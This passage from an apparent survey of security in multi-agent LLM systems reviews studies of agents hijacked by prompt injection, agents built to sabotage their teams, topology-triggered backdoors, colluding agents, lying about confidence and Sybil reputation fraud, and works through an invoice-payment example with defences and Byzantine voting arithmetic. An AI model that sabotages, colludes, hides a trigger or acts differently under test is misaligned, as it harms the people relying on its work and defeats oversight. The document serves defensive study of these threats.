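*ACIARENA* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for comparing team designs, because a single attack, even a successful one, reveals little about which designs are vulnerable. Each of its 1,356 test cases pairs a harmless task in mathematics, coding, science or medicine with one of 28 attacks. The attacks are designed to make the team do something unintended, to spoil its work or to extract confidential information. The researchers ran the tests on six systems, including AutoGen and MetaGPT, with three language models and one hostile agent at a time.

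Coding tasks were the most dangerous. With GPT-4o-mini, attempts to hijack coding tasks succeeded every time against MetaGPT and against LLM Debate, a system in which agents argue towards an answer. They succeeded 81% of the time against AutoGen and 20% against CAMEL, a system in which agents play assigned roles. On medical tasks, the rates ranged from zero to 47%. CAMEL's low rates are weak evidence that it resists attacks, because even without an attack it solved only 14% of the coding tasks and 7% of the medical ones. An and colleagues acknowledge that a system may fail to carry out an attacker's instructions because it is bad at following instructions in general.

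They scored each attack by searching the team's final answer for particular text or by asking a language model to judge the answer. This measures whether the attacker's content reached the answer, while Triedman and colleagues measured whether the team tried to run the attacker's program. The benchmark also combines three kinds of attack: planting text in an agent's input or memory, rewriting the profile that defines an agent's role, and altering messages in transit. The first matches the compromised agent as defined here, but the second can also represent an agent that was hostile from the start, and the third requires control of the channel that carries the messages. The combined success rates are useful for comparing designs, but they do not show how often a hostile document alone would succeed.

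*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, tested 14 attack routes against a team of six agents, including an orchestrator, a retrieval agent and a compliance agent. Three routes began with the user's input, four with tool outputs and four with messages between agents, while the other three manipulated the orchestrator. Text planted in tool outputs succeeded in 43% of attempts. Four layered controls at the boundaries between agents reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

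| Control | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Signed messages with a record of where their content came from | Injection between agents fell by 91% |
| Cleaning of inputs and outputs at each agent's boundary | Injection through tool outputs fell by 78% |
| Only the tools each role needs | Agents could no longer gain extra privileges |
| Monitoring for unusual messages between agents | Caught 84% of attacks that spread through the team |

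A signature alone would not stop a hijacked agent, because the agent signs hostile messages just as it signs its others. The record of origin is more useful, since it can show the orchestrator that an "approval" from the compliance agent began as text in an outside document.

The fall to 4.2% is encouraging but hard to assess. The abstract and slides of *Beyond Single-Model Injection* don't identify the language models or give the number of attempts. The slides report that attackers who adapt to a defence succeed over 85% of the time when it relies on a single mechanism, but they give no comparable figure for the four controls together. Even a true rate of 4.2% would be worrying for a company that accepts e-mail from anyone. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker who sent 50 e-mails would have about an 88% chance of at least one success. That chance would be lower if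 the e-mails were all copies of the same one, and might be higher if the attacker learned from each failure.

### Partial control and recovery

An attacker who compromises an agent gains the agent's access but often only partial control over what it does. The agent still has its original task, which competes with the planted instructions. Copilot, for example, could answer the user's question and leak data in the same reply. The compromise is harder to notice when the agent does nearly all of its work properly. The attacker also has to write the instructions in advance, usually without seeing the agent's system prompt or the rest of its context. The competing task and the attacker's limited knowledge help explain why identical attempts can succeed in one run and fail in the next.

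The compromise may end with the session, or it may continue into later ones if the agent has saved the planted text to its memory. The researchers who found EchoLeak wrote their e-mail to match many topics, and it would have stayed in the mailbox, where Copilot could retrieve it again for another question. If the team has already run the attacker's program, the attacker no longer needs the agent, and the owner must also deal with an ordinary computer break-in.

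Recovery is still simpler than with an agent built to do harm, because the model and its original instructions are sound. The owner has to remove the hostile text from every place the agent reads, including its memory, shared files and messages to other agents, and restart it from a clean state. Somebody also has to replace any passwords or keys the agent could reach and review what it did under the attacker's influence.

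None of these studies reports restoring a hijacked team and then checking whether the attack returned. The closest evidence comes from An and colleagues, who tested a defence that trims each agent's state after every step to the information the task requires. On coding tasks in AutoGen, it cut successful hijackings from 93% to 8% and thefts of information from 54% to less than 1%. It did much less against attempts to spoil the work, which still succeeded 83% of the time, and in another system, AgentVerse, it raised their success rate from 60% to 74%. The trimming probably keeps false facts about the task because they look relevant. An owner who removes only text that reads like an instruction could also leave such facts in place.

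### The reader agent in the invoice system

The reader is the obvious way into the invoice system because anyone can e-mail it. A thief can already put any amount and account number on a false invoice without hijacking anything, but hijacking the reader lets the thief affect other people's invoices too. If the reader processes the morning's e-mail in a single context, hidden text in one attachment can make it change the account number on a genuine invoice it opens later. The hidden text can also make the reader copy instructions into a record, which the checker will receive as a message from a fellow agent.

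The payer is the deputy here, because it holds the bank credential. The bank sees a valid signature, and the queue shows three agents doing their usual jobs in the usual order. The best evidence of the attack is the hidden text in the original attachment, so the firm should keep every attachment as it arrived.

If the reader started each invoice with an empty context, text planted in one invoice could not affect how it reads the others. A simple program could also accept a record into the queue only if the order number fits the firm's format, the amount is a number and the supplier is on the firm's list. That would leave almost no room for a sentence addressed to the checker. A false account number in the correct format would still pass, but the bank would block the payment if the account were not on its list of approved accounts, which the previous section proposed as protection against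 mistakes.

Another remedy for mistakes, having a checker read the original invoice, becomes risky once an attacker is involved. The checker can catch the reader's copying errors, but it also reads any hidden text, so one attachment could hijack both agents. A conventional text-recognition program would be safer because it does not follow instructions. It could extract the account number from an image of the page and compare it with the reader's record, though it can misread a digit.

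The reader meets two of Willison's three conditions for a leak, since it handles confidential invoices and text from strangers. It can write only to the queue, so it can't send data out directly. But the finance officer also reads the queue, and if the officer's software loads pictures from outside addresses, a hijacked reader could leak data much as Copilot did. The firm should set that software to display only plain text.

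If the firm discovers a hijacking, it should suspend the payer first, because that agent sends out the money. It can then remove the hostile e-mail from the reader's mailbox and keep a copy as evidence. A poisoned record left in the queue could mislead the checker weeks later, when it searches old messages, but deleting the record would destroy part of the audit trail. The firm can instead mark the record so that the checker's search skips it.

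After restarting the reader and the checker with empty contexts, the firm should reprocess every invoice received since the hostile e-mail and compare the new records with the old ones. If an account number has changed, a payment may have gone to the wrong account. The officer can still cancel it if the bank's overnight hold has not ended.

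## The malicious agent: a saboteur that behaves like a colleague

A malicious agent, unlike a hijacked one, is hostile from the day it joins, though it may do most of its job well. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how much damage such an agent can do to a team while appearing to help.

### One saboteur in a team

All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. One of them, in a random position, had secret instructions to spoil the work while playing its role convincingly. The teams had one of three structures. In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out parts of the task, every message passes through it, and a validator checks the results. In a decentralised team, equal agents discuss the task and vote on the answer. In a layered team, an analyst divides the task, specialists solve the parts, and a validator below them combines and checks the solutions.

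The saboteur used one of four methods. It argued for a defensible but inferior solution, presented an invented fact as common knowledge, steered the team towards a slightly different question, or dragged out the discussion by raising needless concerns. A cautious or mistaken colleague might do any of these things. The table gives the share of 100 programming tasks that each team solved.

| Sabotage | Decentralised | Centralised | Layered |
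|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 72% | 76% |
| Inferior solution | 74% | 67% | 72% |
| Invented fact | 55% | 61% | 66% |
| Shifted question | 51% | 56% | 62% |
| Delay | 77% | 70% | 73% |

The reported uncertainty is four to five points either way, so the smaller differences mean little. The largest loss on multiple-choice questions was 16 points. Delay barely affected accuracy on any kind of task, but it increased the number of tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) by 15% to 83%. A vendor paid per token would have a motive to sell such an agent.

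On school mathematics problems, a saboteur that shifted the question cut a layered team's score from 94% to 69%, but a decentralised team's only from 96% to 89%. These results don't fit Xie and colleagues' view that layered teams are the most robust. Adding agents did not reduce the saboteur's influence. When a decentralised team with the same kind of saboteur grew from three agents to six, its accuracy on programming tasks fell from 56% to 31%. Teams without a saboteur may also do worse as they grow, so sabotage may not explain the whole drop.

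### Detecting and removing the saboteur

The same researchers built a detector, AgentXposed, that relies on what the agents write and do and needs no access to their prompts. A language model scores each agent on the six traits, including honesty, of the HEXACO personality model from psychology. If an agent's scores drift too far from its early ones, the detector asks the agents follow-up questions modelled on a police interview technique.

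Depending on the team and the method of sabotage, the detector found 56% to 78% of the saboteurs, and 75% to 84% of its accusations were correct. Delay was the hardest method to detect. Saboteurs that didn't try to disguise themselves were much easier to find, with detection rates of up to 95%.

These accusations concerned teams under attack. In a company where most teams are honest, a larger share would be false. The detector is also weaker against an agent that was hostile from the start, because such an agent has no honest early behaviour to drift from. The detector then has to depend on its questions and on comparisons with the other agents.

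Xie and colleagues then tried two responses to a saboteur that argued for inferior solutions. Removing the saboteur raised accuracy by around ten points in several tests of knowledge and arithmetic. On programming tasks, however, removal made all three kinds of team less accurate, possibly because they had lost a worker. Reminding the saboteur of its proper role worked better on those tasks, raising accuracy by two to four points. But this saboteur was an ordinary model with a hostile prompt, and a reminder would probably achieve little against an agent trained to do harm.

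### Three ways in

A malicious agent can enter most easily through an open network, which admits agents from anybody. ERC-8004 is a standard for such networks that records agents' identities and ratings on public blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined its use on three blockchains up to May 2026. More than 170,000 agents had registered, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. Registration therefore reveals very little about what an agent does or who is behind it.

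A supplier can also deliver a model with a hidden trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes this as a conditional policy: the system behaves maliciously when a certain condition holds and normally otherwise. The trigger can be a combination of ordinary words or something in the agent's surroundings, so a buyer cannot test every possibility. The risk grows when agents choose models or add-ons while they work, as *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) points out, because the buyer may not know in advance which models to test.

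A trigger can depend on whether the model is working in a team. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write safe code when its prompt described a lone assistant and to add one security flaw when the prompt described a team of agents. On new tasks, it added a flaw in none of 108 attempts as a lone assistant and in nearly all of 108 as part of a team, so a buyer who tested it only by itself would have missed the problem. The code still did its job in 99% of cases. When told that a person would review its work, the model still added flaws in 105 of 108 attempts.

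Wang and Mannby also used a stronger model to audit a mixed sample of outputs from both settings. It reported a hidden policy in all ten audits of the altered model, but also in nine of ten audits of the unaltered one, so the verdict barely distinguished them. Its explanations were more useful, correctly identifying teamwork as the trigger in nine audits of the altered model and none of the unaltered one. This suggests that giving a model the same tasks in different settings and comparing the results could help expose a hidden policy. However, this trigger was unusually easy to find because it worked almost every time and the sample already included the right setting. The experiment also only described a team in the prompt, and the model did not actually work in one.

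The third way in requires no deception about who owns the agent. When several companies' agents work together, one may faithfully serve a rival principal at everyone else's expense. *SYLVA* (2026), a design for markets in which agents hire one another, gives the example of a middleman that resells another agent's work at a higher price and may hide where the work came from. The middleman's owner would see a profitable agent that works as intended.

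### What malice adds

A malicious agent may handle a thousand cases correctly so that it is trusted when it sabotages the next one. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) uses the term oscillation for building a reputation and then exploiting it, possibly more than once. An agent that knows how it is checked can also choose sabotage that the checks do not cover. For example, if the owner measures only accuracy, the agent can waste money.

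A malicious agent can also shift the blame. In another attack that *SYLVA* covers, a planning agent deliberately sends bad instructions to specialists. The specialists fail their quality checks and lose the deposits they put up to guarantee good work. On the record, several specialists then appear incompetent, while nobody has rejected the planner's own output.

If the network identifies and expels a malicious agent, its owner can register it again under another name. The usual protection, according to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, is to distrust newcomers until they have proved themselves, which also penalises honest ones. An owner can get around this by using several identities at once (a Sybil attack) and having them recommend one another.

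ERC-8004 does not allow owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can open other accounts and post ratings from those. Xiong and colleagues found signs of coordinated false identities among 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. After they removed those reviewers' ratings, between 16% and 87% of the rated agents had no valid ratings left. Creating or ruining a reputation typically cost less than six US cents.

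*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Moltbook, a social network for agents, as evidence of fabricated identities because researchers could trace its more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. That ratio alone does not prove fraud, since a person can openly run many agents. The harm begins when others mistake those agents for independent participants. A rule that counts votes protects against a lone liar only if it prevents one owner from casting many votes.

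### Collusion, and how *TAMAS* measures it

Malicious agents can also collude, coordinating against the interests of the system or its principals. *TAMAS*, which appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2026, tests a lone saboteur and a colluding group. Its teams of four agents work in education, law, finance, healthcare or news, and the saboteurs have hostile instructions in their system prompts. It includes 50 test cases for each kind of attack.

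The lone saboteur returns false results, arbitrary results or none at all. The sabotage succeeded in 20% to 70% of cases across three arrangements of the AutoGen framework and ten language models. But the benchmark counts any failed task as a success for the saboteur, and some teams often failed without one. For example, a team of GPT-4 agents taking turns in a fixed order made only 31% of the tool calls that harmless tasks required. Some of the failures credited to the saboteur were therefore probably ordinary errors.

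Collusion succeeded much less often. The paper's text gives a range of 2% to 16%, but its detailed results for AutoGen run from 0% to 34%. Success required both colluding agents to use their harmful tools, and often only one did. Across AutoGen and a second framework, at least one of the two used its harmful tool in 10% to 48% of cases. The low success rates therefore reflect the agents' poor coordination more than their teams' resistance. Better models might coordinate more reliably, and in a real system one agent's part of the plan could be harmful enough on its own.

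The researchers also tried a saboteur that used only persuasion, and it failed every time. Xie and colleagues' saboteurs, however, misled their teams with words alone. The tasks may explain the difference, since it is easier to argue for a wrong answer to a question than for an openly harmful action.

Agents from the same supplier may not need to communicate to collude. If their models share the same trigger, each agent can do its part when the trigger appears, and their messages will contain no trace of an agreement.

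### Sabotage in a chain of delegation

Malicious agents have more freedom to act when nobody oversees the whole task. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou et al., 2026) studied teams in which each agent does part of a task and passes the rest to another agent it chooses. The agents have different owners, and no orchestrator sees all the steps. Each team had four agents, one of them malicious, and worked on tasks that no agent had enough information to solve alone. The researchers ran 20 tasks five times for each of 13 attacks on correctness, cost or confidentiality.

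| Aim | What the malicious agent does | Effect with GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Gives the user a false answer | 100% of otherwise solved tasks fail |
| Wrong answer | Tells an honest agent to give a false answer | 86% fail |
| Wrong answer | Passes on a false intermediate result | 46% fail |
| Higher cost | Pads the task with long text | 7.7 times as many input tokens |
| Higher cost | Always delegates to the least capable colleague | 2.7 times as long |
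| Stolen information | Asks a colleague for its stored past tasks | Obtains 94% of the relevant content |

These results cover only the runs in which the malicious agent received some work, which was 63% to 74% of runs with this model. The false answer therefore spoiled about 70% of solvable tasks overall. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, leaked less of its stored information (55%) but was more vulnerable to false intermediate results (86%). Without an attack, it solved only 38% of the tasks, compared with 91% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

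A malicious agent is less effective when it tells an honest agent to give a false answer than when it gives the answer itself, but the result then carries the honest agent's name. Laws and colleagues' defence aims to prevent this shift of blame. Each agent signs its message and includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can secretly alter an honest agent's message or what came before it. After the task, an auditor checks the signatures, and a language model reads the record to decide who is responsible.

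The auditor's suspects included the malicious agent in 98% of cases, but the average precision was 83%. The difference comes from four attacks in which the signatures narrowed the blame only to two neighbouring agents, one of them innocent. Laws and colleagues expect repeated incidents to reveal which of the two is guilty, but that will work only if the guilty agent cannot keep changing its identity.

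The auditor's instructions made a large difference. On seven of the attacks, the auditor identified the culprit 64% of the time when a prompt from earlier research asked it which agent had made a mistake. It identified the culprit 96% of the time when the prompt asked which agent was malicious and listed an attacker's possible aims. When the malicious agent stole one colleague's stored tasks, the rate rose from 14% to 100%. The thief can leave the final answer correct, so an auditor looking for the mistake behind a wrong answer misses the theft. But the second prompt also came with timings and a count of the steps, so the wording may not account for the whole improvement.

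Both prompts require the auditor to name an agent, and the second states that exactly one agent is malicious. The results therefore do not show how often the auditor would accuse an agent in an honest team. The study also assumes that malicious agents do not collude. If two of them worked together, an auditor that named only one would leave the other in place.

### What a malicious agent still cannot do

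The attacker in Laws and colleagues' study can lie, delay and refuse to work, but it cannot impersonate another agent, alter messages between others, or read their memory. The results show that it can ask a colleague for confidential information, but it gets that information only if the colleague shares it.

How far an attacker can impersonate an agent depends on how the system identifies its agents. Signatures work because each agent has a secret key that the others do not know. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes systems that instead recognise an agent by its place in the sequence of steps. Any process that answers from that place passes for the legitimate agent, so an attacker with access to it needs no stolen key. A good opportunity arises when the system repeats a call after an error.

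### A dishonest checker in the invoice system

Suppose the vendor of the checker agent in the invoice system built it to approve every invoice from one supplier, and the vendor and supplier share the proceeds. The supplier sends an invoice for €8,000 that matches no order. The reader copies it correctly, the checker writes "match", and the payer pays. The list of approved accounts does not block the payment, because this is one of the firm's real suppliers. The finance officer could cancel the transfer during the bank's overnight hold, but has no reason to look at it.

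The checker can't impersonate the reader, because the queue labels each message with its sender. It therefore needs the supplier's help. The bank's daily total limits the loss. If the checker's vendor also built the reader, the supplier would not have to send anything, so the firm should buy the two agents from different vendors.

The checker would probably score very well in a test on last year's invoices. The firm would learn more by taking invoices that match no order, changing only the supplier's name, and comparing the verdicts. That test could miss a less obvious trigger, such as one supplier combined with a certain range of amounts. The officer can also send false invoices through the ordinary mailbox and cancel any resulting payments during the overnight hold. These tests should look like normal work, in case the checker behaves better when it recognises a test.

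Part of the job does not need an agent. A short program can look up the order number and compare the amounts, whatever the checker's vendor intended. The firm can use the agent for harder cases, such as goods that appear under different names in the order and the invoice.

If the firm finds the trigger, restarting the checker will not help, because a fresh copy has the same trigger. The firm can't trust an older version from the vendor either, since it has no evidence that any version was honest. It has to cut off the checker's access and refuse the vendor's other products, including any that the vendor sells under a new name. It also needs a replacement before the payer resumes work, because the checker was one of the main checks on invoices.

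The firm must then review the checker's past work. After a hijacking, the review can start from the hostile e-mail, but here it has to go back to the checker's first day. The firm should compare every "match" with the original invoice and the order file, starting with the suspect supplier. It should also check the "no match" verdicts, because the vendor may have wanted to delay payments to that supplier's competitors. Until the review ends, the replacement checker should ignore the old verdicts when it searches the queue.

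The original attachments can clear the reader if they show that it copied the invoices correctly. The supplier took part in the fraud, so it is unlikely to return the money when asked.

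## Faulty and malicious agents in one team: why one defence does not serve both

A firm that catches its checking agent approving a bad invoice does not yet know whether the agent is faulty or malicious. It would not need to find out if a single defence worked against both. Computer scientists have had a theory of such defences since around 1980, but its guarantees depend on assumptions that often do not hold for teams of language models.

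### The Byzantine generals

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes an army camped around an enemy city. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree whether to attack or retreat, but some may be traitors who want to prevent agreement. In the basic version, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he gave.

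The generals represent computer processors, and a "loyal" general is a processor that works correctly. A failing device can send a weak electrical signal that one processor reads as 0 and another as 1, which has the same effect as a traitor who tells two colleagues different things. The theory therefore deliberately treats error and treason alike, defining a Byzantine fault as any deviation from the agreed procedure, whatever its cause. Most of the mathematics was done before the problem was described in terms of traitors, and in a note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport recalls that the main reason for writing the paper was to give the problem its new name.

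Three generals cannot reliably agree on a plan if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a loyal commander orders lieutenants A and B to attack, but B is a traitor and tells A that the order was to retreat. A must still attack, because a loyal lieutenant has to obey a loyal commander. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and he orders A to attack and B to retreat. B truthfully reports his order to A. A has received the same messages as before, so he must attack again. By the same reasoning, B must follow the order he received directly, so he retreats, and the two loyal lieutenants have done opposite things. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this have also "proved" false results, but a rigorous proof exists.

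A fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell one another what the commander ordered, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the other two reports outweigh his. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they compare the same three reports and reach the same decision. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to survive f traitors, which means four members for one traitor, seven for two and ten for three.

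Signatures make the problem easier. If nobody can forge or alter a signed order, the lieutenants can catch a commander who signs contradictory orders by comparing them. Three generals can then reach agreement despite one traitor, and larger groups can do so with any number of traitors. But this works only if a general can tell that an expected message is missing. On a network with no known limit on delays, a general cannot tell whether the sender is a traitor or the messenger is slow, and the group needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors even with signatures.

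A group with enough computers to survive crashes may still fail if faulty members vote both ways on the same change, because surviving that takes more computers. Suppose n computers keep copies of the same record and vote on each change, and up to f of them may never answer. The group can wait for only n − f votes, and any two sets of that size share at least n − 2f members. If faulty members can only stop working, one shared member is enough to prevent two contradictory decisions, so 2f + 1 computers suffice. If faulty members can vote both ways, the two sets must share at least f + 1 members to guarantee that one of them is honest, which takes 3f + 1 computers.

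*A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models Network* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to a network of language models, but counts voting weight instead of agents. In any such scheme, the guarantee fails if hostile agents gain more than a third of the weight, however few they are. A malicious agent that builds up trust by doing good work might therefore break the guarantee on its own.

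### The price of assuming the worst

Treating every fault as Byzantine, whatever its cause, is safe for agreement but requires more redundancy than milder faults need. In 1988 Thambidurai and Park divided faults into three kinds. A member with an asymmetric fault sends different values to different peers, while one with a symmetric fault sends every peer the same wrong value. They called a fault benign if every working member can recognise it, as with a missing or garbled message.

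Their algorithm lets n members agree if

n > 2a + 2s + b + r,

where a, s and b are the numbers of asymmetric, symmetric and benign faults. The number r counts the rounds in which members relay what they have heard, and it must be at least a. The table applies the formula to three groups that each contain three faulty members.

| Faulty members | 2a + 2s + b + r | Members needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three that tell different peers different things | 6 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 9 | 10 |
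| One of these, and two that send everyone the same wrong value | 2 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 7 | 8 |
| One of these, and two that are visibly broken | 2 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 6 |

The first row gives the same answer as the Byzantine formula. A designer who knows that two of the three faults will be visible needs only six members instead of ten, which saves money if each member is a language model billed for every question. The saving depends on knowing the faults in advance. If one of the two broken members turns out to be a liar, the group needs eight members.

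The formula still holds, but the original algorithm was flawed, even though its designers had published a proof. Lincoln and Rushby found the flaw while checking the algorithm by formal methods, and they supplied a corrected version in *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model* (1993). A voting scheme for agents that has been tested on only a few examples could also have undetected flaws.

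These kinds of fault describe an agent's behaviour, which does not reliably show its intent. An agent that misreads an invoice will usually give everyone the same wrong amount. But language model output is partly random, so an honest agent may also give two colleagues different answers to the same question. A malicious agent can choose whichever kind of fault does the most damage, including one that looks like an ordinary error.

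Some members act in their own interest without being faulty or malicious. The BAR model, which Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues proposed in 2005, includes them by distinguishing Byzantine members, altruistic members that follow the rules even against their own interest, and rational members that break the rules when they benefit from doing so. Suppose a vendor earns a fee for each invoice its agent checks and saves money by having the agent copy another vendor's verdict. The firm could make honest work more profitable by withholding the fee whenever the agent fails a hidden test. The same penalty would not deter a vendor who stands to gain more from fraud, and it cannot make a faulty agent more accurate.

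### Seven checkers, two of them hostile

Designing only for honest mistakes is risky too. Suppose the firm in the invoice example replaces its checker with seven that vote on whether each invoice matches an order. Each checker is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least four are wrong on the same invoice, which happens 3.3% of the time.

If a thief controls two of the seven checkers and has them always vote for the wrong answer, the majority is wrong whenever at least two of the five honest checkers err. This happens 26.3% of the time. To bring the error rate back to about 3%, the firm would need 15 checkers, 13 of them honest.

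This panel has the seven members that the Byzantine formula requires for two traitors, but that guarantees only that the honest members will agree on what everyone voted, not that the majority will be right. Lamport and colleagues argue that a few traitors can sway a vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan can be called bad. This is reasonable for a battle plan, but an invoice either matches an order or it doesn't. The honest checkers split three to two in favour of the right answer 20.5% of the time, and the thief's two votes then reverse the result. In another 5.8% of cases, most of the honest checkers are wrong anyway.

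The theory also assumes that every working processor produces the same output from the same input, but honest language models don't. If the firm counted each wrong vote as a Byzantine fault, the two hostile checkers would already reach its limit of two. An error by any of the five honest checkers would then exceed the limit, and on 67% of invoices at least one of them makes an error.

The firm could require more than a simple majority of votes before it pays an invoice, and send invoices that fall short to the finance officer. The table shows the effect this would have.

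| "Match" votes required | Genuine invoices held up, all seven honest | False invoices paid, all seven honest | False invoices paid, two hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 26.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 14.8% | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| 6 of 7 | 42.3% | 0.04% | 0.7% |

Requiring six votes would stop nearly all false invoices even with two hostile checkers. But in an honest team, the officer would have to examine 42% of the genuine invoices by hand. If mistakes are the only danger, a simple majority is probably good enough. The right rule depends on how likely the firm thinks it is that somebody has corrupted a checker, which it cannot learn from the checkers' average accuracy.

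A trial of the panel could also mislead the firm. If the thief's two checkers answered correctly throughout the trial, the majority would be wrong only when at least four of the other five erred, or 0.7% of the time, so the panel would look more accurate than an honest one. Once it was in use, a thief who sent four false invoices would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one past a simple majority, compared with 13% if all seven checkers were honest.

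All these figures are for checkers that err independently. Checkers built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so real panels are likely to do worse than calculated, with or without a thief.

### One liar among seven language models

In an experiment with real models, a team defence worked against mistakes but failed against a lie. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed this defence, in which agents weigh one another's answers by confidence. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, then adopts the answer of a more confident agent if there is one. The team chooses the answer with the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

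They tested this on teams of seven agents, six of which they call malicious. Those six simply ran on a weaker model (GPT-3.5-turbo, against GPT-4o-mini for the seventh) and had no hostile instructions. When each agent could exchange messages with all the others, the team's average accuracy rose from 70% to 90% on ten mathematics questions, but only from 26% to 30% on ten questions that tested judgement about safety. Another version, which read confidence from the models' internal states, reached 100% on both sets. That version requires access to the internal states of every agent, which another company would be unlikely to grant.

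The experiment by Zheng and colleagues does not support their conclusion that teams of language models often exceed the classical limit, under which fewer than a third of the members may be Byzantine. That limit covers members that may do anything at all, whereas the agents in the experiment tried to answer correctly and reported their confidence honestly. The researchers also picked questions on which the two models differed in accuracy, which favoured any method that could identify the more accurate model.

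Lee, Yun and colleagues (*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, 2026) added an agent that lied about its confidence. Most of their teams had four honest agents on a strong model, two honest agents on a weak one, and one adversary. The adversary sent an old answer to an unrelated question and claimed a confidence of 1.0. Under Zheng and colleagues' rule, any less confident agent would adopt the adversary's answer. Six honest agents with a confidence of 0.95 could not outvote it, because the rule compares average confidence before it counts supporters.

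The researchers' own method does not use what agents report about themselves. Each agent scores its colleagues' answers, discards up to three that score lower than its own, and revises its answer using the rest. The team repeats this six times. The table shows average accuracy before and after the exchange in teams where every agent could communicate with every other.

| Questions | Strong and weak models | Trusting reported confidence | Scoring by the receiver |
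|---|---|---|---|
| 30 on common sense | GPT-5, GPT-4o | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| 100 in mathematics | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| Full MATH-500 benchmark | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
| Five full common-sense benchmarks | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.7% → 34.7% | 46.9% → 48.9% |

These averages include the adversary, whose answers are nearly always wrong. In the GPT-5 test, when the honest agents trusted reported confidence, their own average fell from about 81% before the exchange to 17% after it. GPT-5 fell as far as the weaker GPT-4o.

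That test had only 30 questions, so a change of a few points would mean little, and the unchanged 69.5% does not prove that the receiver's scores prevented all harm. A fall of more than 50 points is far too large to be chance. The two tests on full benchmarks show smaller falls of 11 and 12 points, so the direction of the result is better established than its size.

Every run contained at least one liar, so the experiment cannot show how the same team would have done if its agents had only made mistakes. The nearest comparison is the earlier test by Zheng and colleagues, in which trusting reported confidence raised accuracy although six of the seven agents were weak. The two tests used different models, questions and mixes of agents, so the gap between their results does not measure the effect of lying alone. The reversal clearly happened because confidence is useful evidence only when agents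 report it honestly, and a liar can report any value.

Adding adversaries did not increase the damage in a separate test on 30 mathematics problems, where Lee, Yun and colleagues replaced the weak honest agents with further adversaries. When agents trusted reported confidence, average accuracy fell by 25 points with one adversary and by 15 with three. The sample is small, and the teams with three adversaries had lost their weak members, so the smaller fall does not mean that extra adversaries reduce the harm. But the result suggests that one false claim is enough to exploit agents' trust in reported confidence. Mistakes usually become more dangerous as they accumulate, so a designer who plans only for mistakes may assume that a single bad agent is harmless.

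Receiver scoring faced an easier attack. It ignores reported confidence, so the adversary's false confidence of 1.0 had no effect on it. The rest of the attack was an answer to a different question, which a capable scorer should easily reject. The experiment does not include a saboteur who writes and argues for a plausible wrong answer, as the saboteurs in *Who's the Mole?* did to mislead their teams. Lee, Yun and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of adversary. They also point out that an overconfident agent could score correct answers too low and discard them.

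A vote would have done better than either receiver scoring or reported confidence in one of the hardest tests. Four honest agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, faced three adversaries on problems from the HMMT mathematics competition. Each honest agent solved every problem alone, so a vote before any discussion would have been right every time, by four to three. After discussion, the honest agents' accuracy was 93% with receiver scoring and 10% with reported confidence. Receiver scoring also takes 91 language-model calls per question in a team of seven, compared with seven for a vote.

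Discussion helped agents that were merely weak. On the MATH-500 benchmark, receiver scoring raised the accuracy of the weak honest agents from 42% to 55% and of the strong ones from 68% to 72%. Lee, Yun and colleagues therefore describe faulty agents as temporarily Byzantine, since other agents may correct them. Correction has no effect on a malicious agent that keeps sending its prepared answer. The firm in the invoice example could let its checkers discuss a difficult case, but it should record their votes beforehand so that a malicious checker cannot erase a correct majority.

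### Planted errors that could be mistakes or sabotage

In an earlier study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025, first released in 2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues measured the damage from one bad agent in six team designs, without separating mistakes from sabotage. They planted errors meant to escape notice and described the resulting agents as "clumsy or even malicious".

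The loss depended on how the team was organised. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where a higher-level agent compares several versions of the work, by 10.5% in flat teams, where agents discuss the work as equals, and by 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent hands its work to the next. The firm's invoice system is linear, the structure with the largest loss. However, only two designs represented each structure, and one of the linear designs and one of the flat ones handled only programming, the task that suffered most. Part of the difference may therefore come from the tasks.

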